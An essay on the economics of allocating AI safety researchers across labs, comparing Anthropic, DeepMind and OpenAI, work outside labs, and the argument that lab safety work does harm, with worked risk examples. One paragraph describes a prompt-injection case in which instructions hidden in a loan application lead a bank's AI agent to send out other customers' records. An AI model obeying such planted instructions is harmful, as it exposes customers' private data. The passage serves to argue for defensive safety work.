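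Suppose two researchers have abilities 2 and 1, and two labs have *f*(*L*) equal to 2 and 1. The labs produce 4 + 1 = 5 units of knowledge if the better researcher works in the larger lab, but only 2 + 2 = 4 if she works in the smaller one. Suppose also that a firm earns 10 from one unit, 16 from two and 20 from four. Hiring the better researcher instead of the other earns the small lab an extra 6, because its output rises from one unit to two, but earns the large lab only an extra 4, because its output rises from two to four. The small lab therefore outbids the large one. The two firms together earn 32 instead of 30, but produce one less unit of knowledge. If that unit would have been worth more than 2 to all firms combined through the public stock, the planner would swap the researchers.

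If the returns were 10, 19 and 30 instead, the large lab would gain 11 from the better researcher and the small lab 9, so she would go to the large lab. Returns to knowledge still diminish in this case, but more slowly. This arrangement maximizes both the firms' own returns and public knowledge, so the planner has no reason to change it. The best researchers go to the smallest labs if each doubling of knowledge is worth less than the one before, and to the largest labs if it is worth more. The dividing line is a logarithmic return, under which every doubling is worth the same amount.

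Canidio proves that the first outcome is inefficient when spillovers are strong enough, and that the second is always efficient for a given set of labs. In practice, returns may flatten quickly over one range and slowly over another. The result then depends on who the researchers are and how large the labs are, and has to be calculated numerically.

Returns might flatten quickly if firms do research mainly to keep up with research done elsewhere. A company often needs its own scientists to understand a new discovery and use it, an ability that economists call absorptive capacity. The most a firm can gain from such research is the value of using everything already known. For a standard family of return functions, this limit is enough to imply that the best researchers work at the smallest labs. Canidio cites evidence that small firms are often more productive in research than large ones, and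 a study by Elfenbein, Hamilton and Zenger (2010) in which productive research workers were more likely to work for small firms. These findings are consistent with the theory but don't show that absorptive capacity is the cause.

When firms also choose the size of their labs, they build them too small, because they ignore the benefit to other firms. A subsidy could make labs larger, but it would not change which researcher works at which lab. In the first example, doubling *f*(*L*) at both labs would raise total knowledge from 4 units to 8. If the next doubling of knowledge were worth less than the one before, the small lab would still hire the better researcher, and the firms would produce 8 units instead of the 10 possible under the other arrangement. Poor sorting also distorts the size of the labs. A firm that hires a better researcher than the planner would give it has even less reason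 to build a large lab, while a firm left with a weaker researcher builds a larger one to compensate.

The full remedy in Canidio's paper combines a subsidy with a tax. A firm receives a subsidy for each unit of knowledge it adds to the public stock, based on the value of that unit to all firms. It also pays a tax on the public knowledge it uses, at a rate equal to its own benefit from a little more of that knowledge. The tax raises exactly enough to pay for the subsidy. Without the tax, the industry could get stuck with every firm producing little knowledge because it expects little public knowledge to be available. A planner could achieve the same result by assigning researchers directly and subsidising labs.

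This scheme would be harder to apply to AI safety. In the model, only firms and researchers benefit from research, so taxing firms according to their benefit covers the whole external benefit. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to the public, so a tax on the labs alone would raise too little.

Canidio also considers researchers who want a scientific reputation, which they can't pass on to their employer. If reputation is a large enough part of the reward, the best researchers will take little or no salary to work in large labs, where they can discover more. That may improve the sorting if spillovers are strong. But the proof relies on cash pay falling to zero for those researchers, so this extension describes frontier labs poorly, though it may describe universities better.

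### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

Ability and lab size plausibly multiply each other in AI safety, at least for research that needs the largest models. A researcher with a good idea for detecting deception can test it more convincingly at a lab with advanced models and plenty of computing power.

Private returns to safety work, which diminish in Tsoy's model too, may flatten quickly. A lab whose products are already safe enough to satisfy customers and avoid lawsuits may gain little from more safety work. Returns to capability research could flatten more slowly, because even a small lead may help to win a very large prize. The best capability researchers would then tend to join the largest labs, and the best safety researchers would tend to join smaller organisations. McAleese's finding that more than half of technical safety staff work outside the large AI companies, universities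 and government is compatible with this. However, he counted people and didn't measure their ability, and many of the organisations on his list are non-profits, which don't hire to maximise profit.

The assumption that fits AI labs worst is that firms are numerous and do not compete for customers. Canidio has in mind industries such as biotechnology, where one firm makes sequencing machines and another makes drugs. But the frontier labs are few and sell similar products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fierce competition among them and growing pay packages for leading talent.

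In such a market, a lab may hire someone partly to keep her away from a rival. In the first example, without the capability job, lab B might stand to lose 0.6 in sales if A hired the researcher. B would then pay up to 1.6 instead of 1.0, and she would go to B because A's best offer is worth only 1.5 to her. The planner would also choose B, although B's higher offer has nothing to do with the public benefit. If *e* were higher at A, the same rivalry would still lead her to B, which would then be the wrong lab.

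Chade and Eeckhout (2020), in *Competing Teams*, model markets in which teams form first and then compete or learn from one another, so each team's payoff depends on who joined the others. This is closer to the situation of rival labs, but the model still assumes a large market. Imamura, Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Stability in Matching with Externalities*, point out that when there are only a few firms, a pair thinking of breaking away must also consider how everyone else will regroup. If lab A hires lab B's best researcher, for instance, B may hire one of A's in return, and A's gain may disappear. They show that matching the best with the best can still be stable under one natural assumption about how the others respond, though a stable arrangement is not necessarily good for the public.

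Secrecy could reverse Canidio's conclusion. In his model, a unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the public stock whichever firm produces it. If the large lab in the example instead publishes nothing and the small lab publishes everything, putting the better researcher in the small lab gives the public two units instead of one. With the first set of returns, the firms also earn more, so the arrangement that Canidio would criticise is the best one available.

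### Colleagues and salary bands

Researchers at the same lab affect one another's work, and the lab has a reason to pay for these effects, even though wages leave out the benefit to outsiders. If a new researcher makes each of nine colleagues worth 0.05 more to the lab, the lab can offer her another 0.45.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky's *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026) proves a general version of this. In their model, a firm's output depends on its productivity and the mix of people it hires, and the firm can pay each worker a different wage. An equilibrium always exists, and it maximises the total value that firms and workers produce. If the most productive firms gain much more from a strong workforce than other firms do, each firm hires people of similar skill, and the best people work at the most productive firms. If extra skill in the same team quickly becomes less useful, firms mix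 strong and weak workers.

So a benefit distorts the sorting in this way only if it reaches people outside the lab. The benefit of a method to colleagues is part of *v*, but when researchers at another lab use the method for free, their gain is part of *e*. The theorem covers only value that some firm captures, so it does not show that AI labs sort safety researchers well. It also cannot show whether there are enough safety researchers, because every firm in the model hires a fixed number of workers.

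The result also requires pay that varies from person to person. Kolotilin and Wolitzky find that when everyone faces the same price, as at a school that charges every pupil the same fee, people can end up too segregated by ability. Rigid salary bands at labs could cause a similar problem, but they are probably a minor cause of bad sorting compared with the missing external benefit. In *Matching and Price Competition*, Bulow and Levin (2005) studied firms that set a salary for each post before they know who will fill it. Pay falls and becomes more equal, but the firms gain almost as much as the workers lose, so little total value disappears.

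### Choosing between professions

Many people who could do safety research could also do capability research, finance or something else. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue in *The Allocation of Talent* that the ablest people go into the occupations where a small advantage in ability earns the most. That advantage earns more when the market is large, when one person's skill can improve a lot of output, and when people get to keep the value they create.

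In one version of their model, the economy has two sectors, and progress in each depends on its most able entrepreneur. The most able people all enter the sector where firms can grow larger. If a hundred of them do, the other sector's best entrepreneur is the 101st most able person in the economy. The first sector would progress just as fast with only its best entrepreneur, so a planner would move the second most able person to the other sector.

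That assumption about progress is extreme, but Murphy and colleagues argue that the waste is not limited to that case, since there is no reason to expect people who follow their own earnings to cluster in the most useful way. The waste is smaller if able people achieve more by working together, or if they have a special talent for one field. Both conditions may hold to some extent in AI.

Capability research has an advantage over safety research on the first and third of their criteria, but perhaps not on the second, since an improvement to a model and a safeguard inside it can both reach every user. Customers will usually pay more for the improvement, and it is easier to credit someone for a better product than for preventing an accident. Murphy and colleagues also suggest that talent avoids workplaces where it is hard to tell who contributed what, and moves to new firms where the founders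 keep the gains. That could also explain the productive scientists at small firms in Canidio's evidence, without relying on absorptive capacity.

Murphy and colleagues also compare productive work with *rent seeking*, which earns money mainly by taking wealth from others. Most jobs mix the two. In a race, some of the return to capability research would count as rent seeking, because part of what a lab gains by moving ahead is a loss to its rivals. The rest comes from products that people find useful. As evidence that the choice of occupation matters, they report that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster and countries with more law students grew more slowly. This is a correlation across countries, and fast growth may attract students to engineering.

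Researchers can also crowd into a popular topic within a field. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models scientists who choose between two versions of a new technology and split any reward equally with others working on the same one. (This is not the Gan who wrote about the race model.) Suppose five people have a 50% chance of earning a reward of 10, or 1.0 each on average. A sixth raises the chance to 54%, which gives each of them 0.9 but adds only 0.4 to the expected total. She would still join them if she could expect only 0.7 from working alone on another topic, and the total would be 0.3 lower than if she had worked alone. A lab that paid researchers for what they each added would avoid this, so the problem is more likely where people share credit or prize money.

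The scientists in this model also ignore any harm from the technology. A planner would still put more than half of them on the harmful version if only that version has made progress and the alternative is likely enough to be harmful too, because further progress could make the harmful version's benefits exceed its harm. The research in the model improves the technology without making it safer, so it is closer to capability research than to safety research. Even so, this result is a reason to doubt that a planner would always want people to leave a dangerous project.

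### Taxes and subsidies

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, study people who choose between well-paid professions and "callings", which pay less but are more rewarding in other ways. An income tax reduces the difference in pay but not the other rewards, so it encourages people to choose callings. If callings tend to benefit third parties more than the well-paid professions do, the tax improves the allocation of talent.

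The worked example shows why an income tax is an imprecise tool. If each employer paid the researcher the full private value of her work, she would earn 2.0 in capability research, or 1.2 at lab A plus 0.3 in other benefits. She would prefer lab A only if the income tax exceeded 62.5%. She would not choose lab B at any tax rate, because it pays less than lab A and offers no other benefits.

In a 2015 draft, Lockwood and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data on American professions. They calculated that the best general income tax would raise welfare by 1.2% compared with no such tax, and that the best subsidy for research professions would raise it by more than 40 times as much. The result relies on estimates of how much each profession helps or harms everyone else per dollar it earns: a benefit of $9.28 for research, $2.28 for teaching and $0.15 for engineering, and a harm of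 $0.10 for law and $0.33 for finance.

These estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. Taken literally, they imply that the research subsidy would raise welfare by about half, largely because of the figure of 9.28. One of the paper's sources estimates that medical research benefits others by more than 15% of GDP. A comparable figure for AI safety would require valuing disasters that did not happen. Each ratio is also a profession's total external benefit divided by its total income, so it describes the average researcher rather than the marginal one whom a subsidy attracts.

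Their "targeted" subsidy corresponds to the uniform subsidy for safety jobs in the worked example, because they assume that every dollar earned in a profession has the same external benefit. If that held for safety research, a funder could ignore which lab people joined. But if the benefit differs greatly between labs, even a subsidy only for safety research could draw many people into the field without moving any of them to the lab where they would do the most good.

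A large subsidy also gives people a reason to relabel their work. Lockwood and colleagues warn of this because the subsidies and taxes in their calculations can reach several hundred percent. The risk is particularly high in AI safety because a project can be both safety and capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a lab divides computing power between safety research, capability research and customers, finds a similar problem. An auditor may correctly record how much computing power goes to safety work, but some of that work may also make the models more capable. According to the paper, labs do not yet keep the accounts such an audit would need.

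## Whether safety researchers should gather at one lab or spread out

The researcher in the two-lab example chose lab A partly because she would enjoy working there, although her work would have done more good at lab B. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, suspected that many people in AI safety had made the same kind of choice. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, he suggested that more of them should consider Google DeepMind. The post probably dates from autumn 2024, judging by one reply that mentions Anthropic's view of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed that September, and another that uses the name Britain's AI Security Institute dropped in February 2025.

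Xu thought Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, which makes the average safety researcher's job more pleasant there and attracts people even if they are needed more elsewhere. DeepMind has plenty of talent and owns a lot of computers, so it may well build the most capable models. Safety researchers should want it to have a strong safety department for that reason. In the terms of the worked example, *a* is higher at Anthropic, while *e* may be higher at DeepMind. Anthropic rents its computers, and Xu worried that a supplier such as Amazon might start a rival lab and stop renting out most of its computers.

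Some of the imbalance might be due to geography or habit. DeepMind had only recently set up a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who wanted to live there may have picked Anthropic for that reason. Xu had also heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind at all, though he had no first-hand evidence.

He conceded that safety researchers at DeepMind face more politics and bureaucracy, and so might get less done. He thought this mattered most if their value came mainly from the research itself, which he found possible but not very plausible. A critic replied that research productivity probably does matter most, and that even someone who mainly wants influence might do better at Anthropic, because DeepMind is larger and harder to change.

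McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at DeepMind, which is only a small imbalance, and the DeepMind figure may be too low. Xu could still be right if the numbers were equal, because DeepMind would need more safety researchers than Anthropic if its models were going to be more dangerous.

Xu considered all this less important than the choice between joining a frontier lab and working elsewhere. He warned that after an AI disaster the public might see lab staff as corrupted, much as some climate campaigners distrust anyone who has worked for an oil company, even to cut its emissions. A commenter replied that some people had left labs for respected posts, such as Paul Christiano, who went from OpenAI to a non-profit and then to the US AI Safety Institute. Xu answered that he meant attitudes after a future disaster, which people's careers so far can't show. If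 he is right, gathering at one lab adds a risk, because a disaster there could discredit much of the field at once.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic still rents its computers, but under large long-term contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, another rival. The suppliers are now competitors, as Xu feared, but one that cut Anthropic off would lose a very large customer, and Amazon would also damage the value of its own stake of roughly 9%.

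The size of Anthropic's computing bills may now be a bigger problem than its dependence on the companies it rents from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before its share sale. A company with commitments that large will find it harder to stop selling its best model for a year, even if its staff sincerely care about safety.

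Google's computing power has not clearly given it the strongest models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, and he singles out OpenAI's Astra as the impressive competitor. McAleese found only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. If safety researchers should go where the models are strongest and the safety staff fewest, they may have more reason to join OpenAI than DeepMind, a possibility Xu's comparison did not consider.

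One of DeepMind's advantages has also shrunk. A commenter in 2024 praised it for thinking more about international coordination than Anthropic did. Its head, Demis Hassabis, supported a "CERN for AI", a joint research body modelled on the European physics laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and coordination between companies and countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

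Anthropic's culture, the main attraction in Xu's account, has come under strain as the company has grown. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep that culture. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and later joined a protest outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

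These are only a few accounts, and people who leave a company usually think less of it than those who stay. They also don't compare Anthropic with DeepMind, and Xu's argument depends on that comparison. The evidence for it is mostly hearsay. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, mentions that safety researchers its author knows at DeepMind find it harder to get resources. The analysis used a language model to classify publications by their titles, 86 from Anthropic's blog and 233 from DeepMind's index of papers. A blog and a full index aren't directly comparable, so a higher share of safety work on Anthropic's blog would be weak evidence about which company supports its safety researchers better.

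### The case for gathering

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thinks a safety-focused lab should be at the frontier. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems with near-human ability, in which case researchers couldn't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods that work today change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

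Anthropic admits that building frontier models involves a difficult trade-off for safety-minded researchers. It may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but researchers who stay too far behind the frontier end up studying obsolete systems. The company adds that research isn't enough, because someone also has to build an organisation that can quickly put new safety methods into real products.

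This is a good argument for doing safety research at a frontier lab, but most of it applies equally to DeepMind. People who favor gathering at Anthropic need to show that an extra researcher achieves more there. Xu's critics offered two reasons to think so. Strong researchers who work side by side learn from one another and give better feedback, so each may become more productive as the group grows. One critic guessed that Anthropic also gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher.

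A commenter named Ray made a different argument, based on the lab as a whole. He thought people should hesitate to work at any frontier lab, but that Anthropic might become "the one actually good scaling lab" (a scaling lab is a frontier lab). He thought Anthropic's culture was not yet good enough but could be fixed because enough people there were committed, whereas DeepMind was too large and too far gone. He believed having at least one good lab would be valuable, though he admitted he found it hard to say why.

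Anthropic's own answer is what it calls a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a careful lab can succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety. Anthropic also says that if AI turns out to be impossible to make safe, its role would be to provide the evidence and warn the world's institutions. Both approaches depend on other organisations, so one excellent lab does much more good if rivals and governments pay attention to it. If they don't, it may achieve little, like the lab that slows down alone in Gan's race model.

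Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, has described when he would pause if he ran an AI company, and his answer depends on the same uncertainty. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* quoted him as saying he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it merely might be dangerous, he would first ask whether a pause would lead other companies and governments to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

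Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the essay that prompted this exchange, defends joining the company but also lists what could go wrong if too many safety researchers gather there. They may start to think alike, or become reluctant to criticise Anthropic. The field would be badly hurt if that one company failed, and some of the researchers might be more useful elsewhere.

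He thinks Anthropic is notably the best place for his particular work, and that having many colleagues with similar concerns is a benefit. Beyond that, he writes, he is "mostly just biting the bullet". This is a reasonable defence of his own choice, but it doesn't generalise well, because most people who join Anthropic could do similar research at another lab.

Carlsmith also thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, mainly because a frontier lab can do useful things that others can't, such as showing the public what its own models do wrong, setting good standards for testing, and supporting regulation from a position of authority. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to take such steps when they would seriously harm its business. He adds that a fair comparison must consider what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

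Gathering safety researchers at Anthropic helps only while the company remains sympathetic to their work, and whether it does depends heavily on its seven founders. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, but outside investors can't easily change its course because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to its prospectus. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors. However, the founders could dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders joined them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

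### Weak links and layers

Another commenter told Xu that the answer depends on whether a lab's safety work is more like an O-ring or a stack of Swiss cheese. The O-ring was a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If safety work is like an O-ring, one weak part ruins the whole effort. Excellent testing is useless if thieves can steal the model or managers ignore the results, so a lone researcher at a lab with several weak parts achieves almost nothing. If safety work is like a stack of Swiss cheese, each new slice covers some of the holes in the others, so even one researcher at a neglected lab makes that lab safer.

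Suppose four safety researchers are available to two labs. Without them, each lab has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%.

Suppose safety works in layers, and each researcher removes 30% of the risk that remains at their lab. Two researchers cut a lab's risk from 40% to 19.6%, so two at each lab leave an overall risk of 35%. If all four join one lab, its risk falls to 9.6% but the other lab's stays at 40%, so the overall risk is 46%. Spreading out is better here because the first researcher at a lab removes 12 percentage points of risk, while the fourth removes about 4.

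Now suppose one or two researchers achieve nothing, but a team of three or more cuts a lab's risk to 5%. Putting two at each lab leaves the overall risk at 64%, the same as with no researchers, while putting all four at one lab lowers it to 43%.

The results change again if each lab uses the other's discoveries. With layers, both labs then benefit from all four researchers, and the overall risk is 18% wherever they work. If only a team helps, four researchers at one lab make both labs safe and the risk falls to 10%, while two researchers at each lab still discover nothing.

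| How researchers reduce risk | Are findings shared? | Two at each lab | Three and one | All four at one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each removes 30% of what remains | No | 35% | 38% | 46% |
| Each removes 30% of what remains | Fully | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Only a team of three or more helps | No | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| Only a team of three or more helps | Fully | 64% | 10% | 10% |

Partial sharing is more realistic, since labs publish some of their safety research and keep some of it private. If a researcher at the other lab is worth half as much as one in-house, the layered version gives 26% for an even split and 27% for gathering, so placement hardly matters.

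Gathering also loses its advantage as the field grows. With six researchers, no sharing between labs and a minimum team of three, putting all six in one lab leaves a 43% risk, while putting three in each of two labs leaves a 10% risk. Once a lab has its minimum team, more recruits there add nothing. If the real minimum were 30 people, Anthropic and DeepMind would both have reached it by McAleese's 2025 count, and another 15 researchers would have done the most good by joining OpenAI together. The O-ring view therefore supports gathering only until a lab reaches the minimum team size, which nobody has measured.

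Obstruction at the less sympathetic lab also matters, but perhaps less than Xu's critics assume. In the layered version without sharing, if researchers at lab B lose so much time to bureaucracy that each removes only 10% of the remaining risk instead of 30%, an even split and putting all four researchers at lab A both leave a risk of about 46%. Putting three at A and one at B leaves 45%. A researcher at B could therefore be only a third as effective as one at A before an even split lost its advantage over putting everyone at A.

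Xu's point about computing power needs a slightly different calculation, because the two labs may not be equally dangerous. Suppose only the lab that builds the strongest model can cause a catastrophe, and lab B has a 70% chance of being that lab. With layers and no sharing, the risk is 31% with four researchers at lab A, 20% with two at each lab, and 19% with four at B. It is lowest, at 18%, with one at A and three at B. The lab more likely to build the strongest model should therefore get more of the researchers, but even a 70% chance isn't high enough to justify sending all of them there.

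### What would change each side's mind

The case for spreading out would be weaker if researchers who moved from Anthropic to DeepMind achieved far less there, by something like the factor of three in the example. Comparing the same people's work before and after a move would be better evidence than comparing the two companies' publications, because the companies may hire different kinds of researcher. The case for gathering would also be stronger if small safety teams repeatedly made no progress until they reached a certain size, at least until each lab had a team of that size. If Google fell well behind in building capable models, Xu's main reason for choosing DeepMind would disappear.

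Defenders of gathering at Anthropic should reconsider if new safety researchers there mostly do work that colleagues would soon have done anyway, while similar recruits at DeepMind or OpenAI start something new. Examples of safety staff at those two labs changing a major decision would count against the idea that only Anthropic can be influenced. A decline in Anthropic's culture would also weaken the case for gathering there, but only if it brought Anthropic close to its rivals' level, since a worse Anthropic might still be the best place to work.

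Ray's conditions were unusually specific. He wanted someone at DeepMind to convince him that they understood how easily a company's formal decision-making can become a sham and could explain why this was fixable, though he acknowledged that confidentiality might prevent anyone from doing so in public. For Anthropic to count as good enough, he wanted its leaders to use some of their standing to explain why the danger of extinction is so hard to remove. He also wanted the company to plan for more than a brief pause when a model reached a danger threshold and, in at least some circumstances, to plan to campaign for governments to shut down frontier development worldwide for 20 years or more.

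Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown goes some way towards this, as does his promise, on the day Anthropic listed its shares, to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. But the Los Angeles Times reports that METR recently found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz found that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By Ray's standard, Anthropic is not yet the one good lab that would justify researchers gathering there.

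## The case for working outside the labs, and the case against helping them

Xu thought the choice between DeepMind and Anthropic mattered less than the choice between a frontier lab and somewhere else. People who advise against joining a lab can mean two different things. Some think that safety work at a lab is useful, but that the same person would do more good at a government institute, an independent evaluator, a university or a company that uses AI. Others think that safety work at a lab makes a catastrophe more likely. If a lab doubled its safety team without taking anyone from those other employers, the first group would be pleased and the second alarmed.

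### Companies that use AI

Suppose a bank rents access to a frontier model and builds an agent that scores loan applications. The lab can train the model to behave well in general, but it doesn't know which databases the bank will connect to the agent, or that the staff who should check the agent's scores will stop reading them after a month. An attacker might hide instructions in an application and get the agent to send out other customers' records. The lab can make its model harder to fool, but the bank decides what the agent can access. A safety specialist at the bank may do more to prevent harms like these than a specialist at the lab.

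Older industries divide safety work in a similar way. Aircraft makers design for safety, but airlines and repair firms must also run safety programmes. Hospitals report side effects that a drug company's trials missed. Cloud providers protect their data centres and leave customers to protect what they put there. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to manage the risk of any model they used, even one from an outside supplier, and to have independent staff challenge it. The European Union's AI Act will likewise require organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as credit scoring, to have competent people oversee it. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

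These examples show that users of a dangerous technology need safety staff, but not that users need them more than makers do. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed largely because of a flaw in their flight-control software, which the airlines' safety departments would have struggled to find.

Companies typically employ 1 to 1.5 cybersecurity specialists per hundred staff, and attackers still get in. If AI safety needed the same ratio, McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would be enough for organisations with a total of 40,000 to 60,000 employees, fewer than work at one very large bank. Companies would therefore have to train most of these specialists themselves, whatever today's safety researchers decide to do. A bank may also need different skills from those of an interpretability researcher.

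Survey evidence on whether such staff make a difference is ambiguous. Sinch, which sells messaging software to businesses, found in 2026 that 74% of organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers had shut them down or rolled them back. Among those with the most developed controls, the figure was 81%. Companies with stronger controls may notice failures that others miss, but they may also run more ambitious agents, or have built their controls because earlier agents failed.

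In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak gives people who mainly worry about much more powerful systems a reason to care about deployment too. He expects no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert AI research and the spread of powerful agents through the economy, so nobody can count on automated researchers to make AI safe before those agents are in wide use. He also expects safety to come from many layers of protection, before and after release, rather than from one brilliant idea.

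Still, companies already have a reason to pay for much of this work, as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model do. A researcher who joins a bank may mostly do work that the bank would have paid for anyway once it understood the risk. And a careful bank can do little about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because that person will use the model elsewhere. The lab has to find and remove such an ability before release. The argument for working at companies that use AI is therefore weaker for catastrophes than for everyday harms.

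### Independence

A safety researcher at a lab who reports a serious danger may cost her employer money, and herself too if she owns shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even reveal that the agreements existed, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Policy staff also have a conflict of interest, because they help to shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

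An evaluator at METR or the UK's AI Security Institute has less to gain from a lab's success than the lab's own staff do, so outsiders have more reason to believe her when she reports that a model is safe. They may also be more likely to believe her when she warns that it is dangerous. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that people very often dismiss a lab's warnings about extinction as good for business. He thought owning shares might help a researcher inside the company, though, because she can tell colleagues that caution will cost her money too. If Xu is right about how the public would treat lab staff after a disaster, independent researchers will be even more valuable then.

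Academics can usually publish without asking a company. Lab staff have some freedom too. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. But he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and he plans to accept shares though he recognises the conflict of interest. Readers can't tell what a less prominent employee would have felt able to write.

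Researchers outside the labs have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator usually needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, so it may hesitate to annoy the lab. A government institute answers to ministers, who may care more about attracting AI investment than about hearing of problems with AI.

### What the labs can offer

For some research, there may be no good substitute for a lab. 80,000 Hours lists advantages of working at one, including stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Researchers studying how a frontier model works internally need its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and perhaps copies saved earlier in training. Protecting those weights from thieves also requires working where the lab keeps them.

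Lab staff are also closer to the decisions. They may hear about a planned release early enough to object, whereas an outside researcher may hear about it from the press. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to add safeguards influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar ones. But it advises against taking a lab job mainly to change the company's culture.

Some of this gap is temporary. If other labs matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, those evaluators would have some of the access that employees have. Researchers outside the labs can also study models with public weights, though the best of those trail the frontier. People can also leave the labs for other institutions. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*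 Such a move may be harder for someone who still owns lab shares, because governments and independent evaluators worry about those ties.

### What happens to a job that someone turns down

A researcher choosing between a lab and a government institute should consider who might do each job if she declines it, as well as how valuable the job is. Suppose she is the best candidate for both, and her work would be worth 10 at the lab and 6 at the institute. If the lab's next applicant is 95% as good, she adds only 0.5 by joining the lab. If the institute pays less and its next applicant is only 60% as good, she adds 2.4 there. Leaving aside what the applicants she displaces would do instead, she should join the institute, even though the lab job is more valuable.

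But if the lab could find nobody else, she would add the whole 10 by joining it. 80,000 Hours considers safety jobs at labs very hard to fill, because they take skill, often years of experience and a thorough understanding of the risks. In November 2026, its job board listed 39 safety, policy and security openings at Anthropic and 28 each at DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed 17 at the non-profit FAR AI, 11 at Apollo Research and 5 at Redwood Research. The labs want many more people, but these listings don't measure how good their second-choice applicants are.

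People also use replaceability to excuse harmful jobs, arguing that someone else would do them anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A job offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case a recruit adds to the work done instead of just replacing someone else. The charity also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight, an objection that applies equally to the numbers above.

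### The argument that safety work at a lab does harm

Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that nobody can make general-purpose models safe while labs keep scaling them up. Engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for, who will use it and where. Labs instead try to build systems for everyone to use for everything, so these systems can fail in far too many ways. He concludes that safety research on such systems adds almost nothing to actual safety.

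Safety work at a lab may make the lab seem much safer. A respected safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and persuade politicians that it will behave responsibly. Remmelt thinks the realistic way to make AI safe is to restrict the labs, and people are less likely to demand restrictions on a company that looks careful. On his account, the main effect of a safety researcher at a lab is to protect it from those restrictions.

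He also argues that safety techniques can make products better, that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire people to build them, and that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that some of the reasons could make a job less valuable but would hardly make it harmful. For example, if safety research can't keep up, its value falls towards zero but not below it. He thought the effect on the lab's reputation, and to some extent the help to its products, could in principle make the value negative.

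Some invented numbers show what the reputational argument requires. Suppose a lab's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and regulators have a 40% chance of stopping the release. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 60% of 10%, or 6%.

| Safety work at the lab | Chance that regulators stop the release | Danger if the lab releases the system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
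| None | 40% | 10% | 6.0% |
| A team that reassures regulators a little | 30% | 8% | 5.6% |
| A team that reassures regulators a lot | 20% | 8% | 6.4% |
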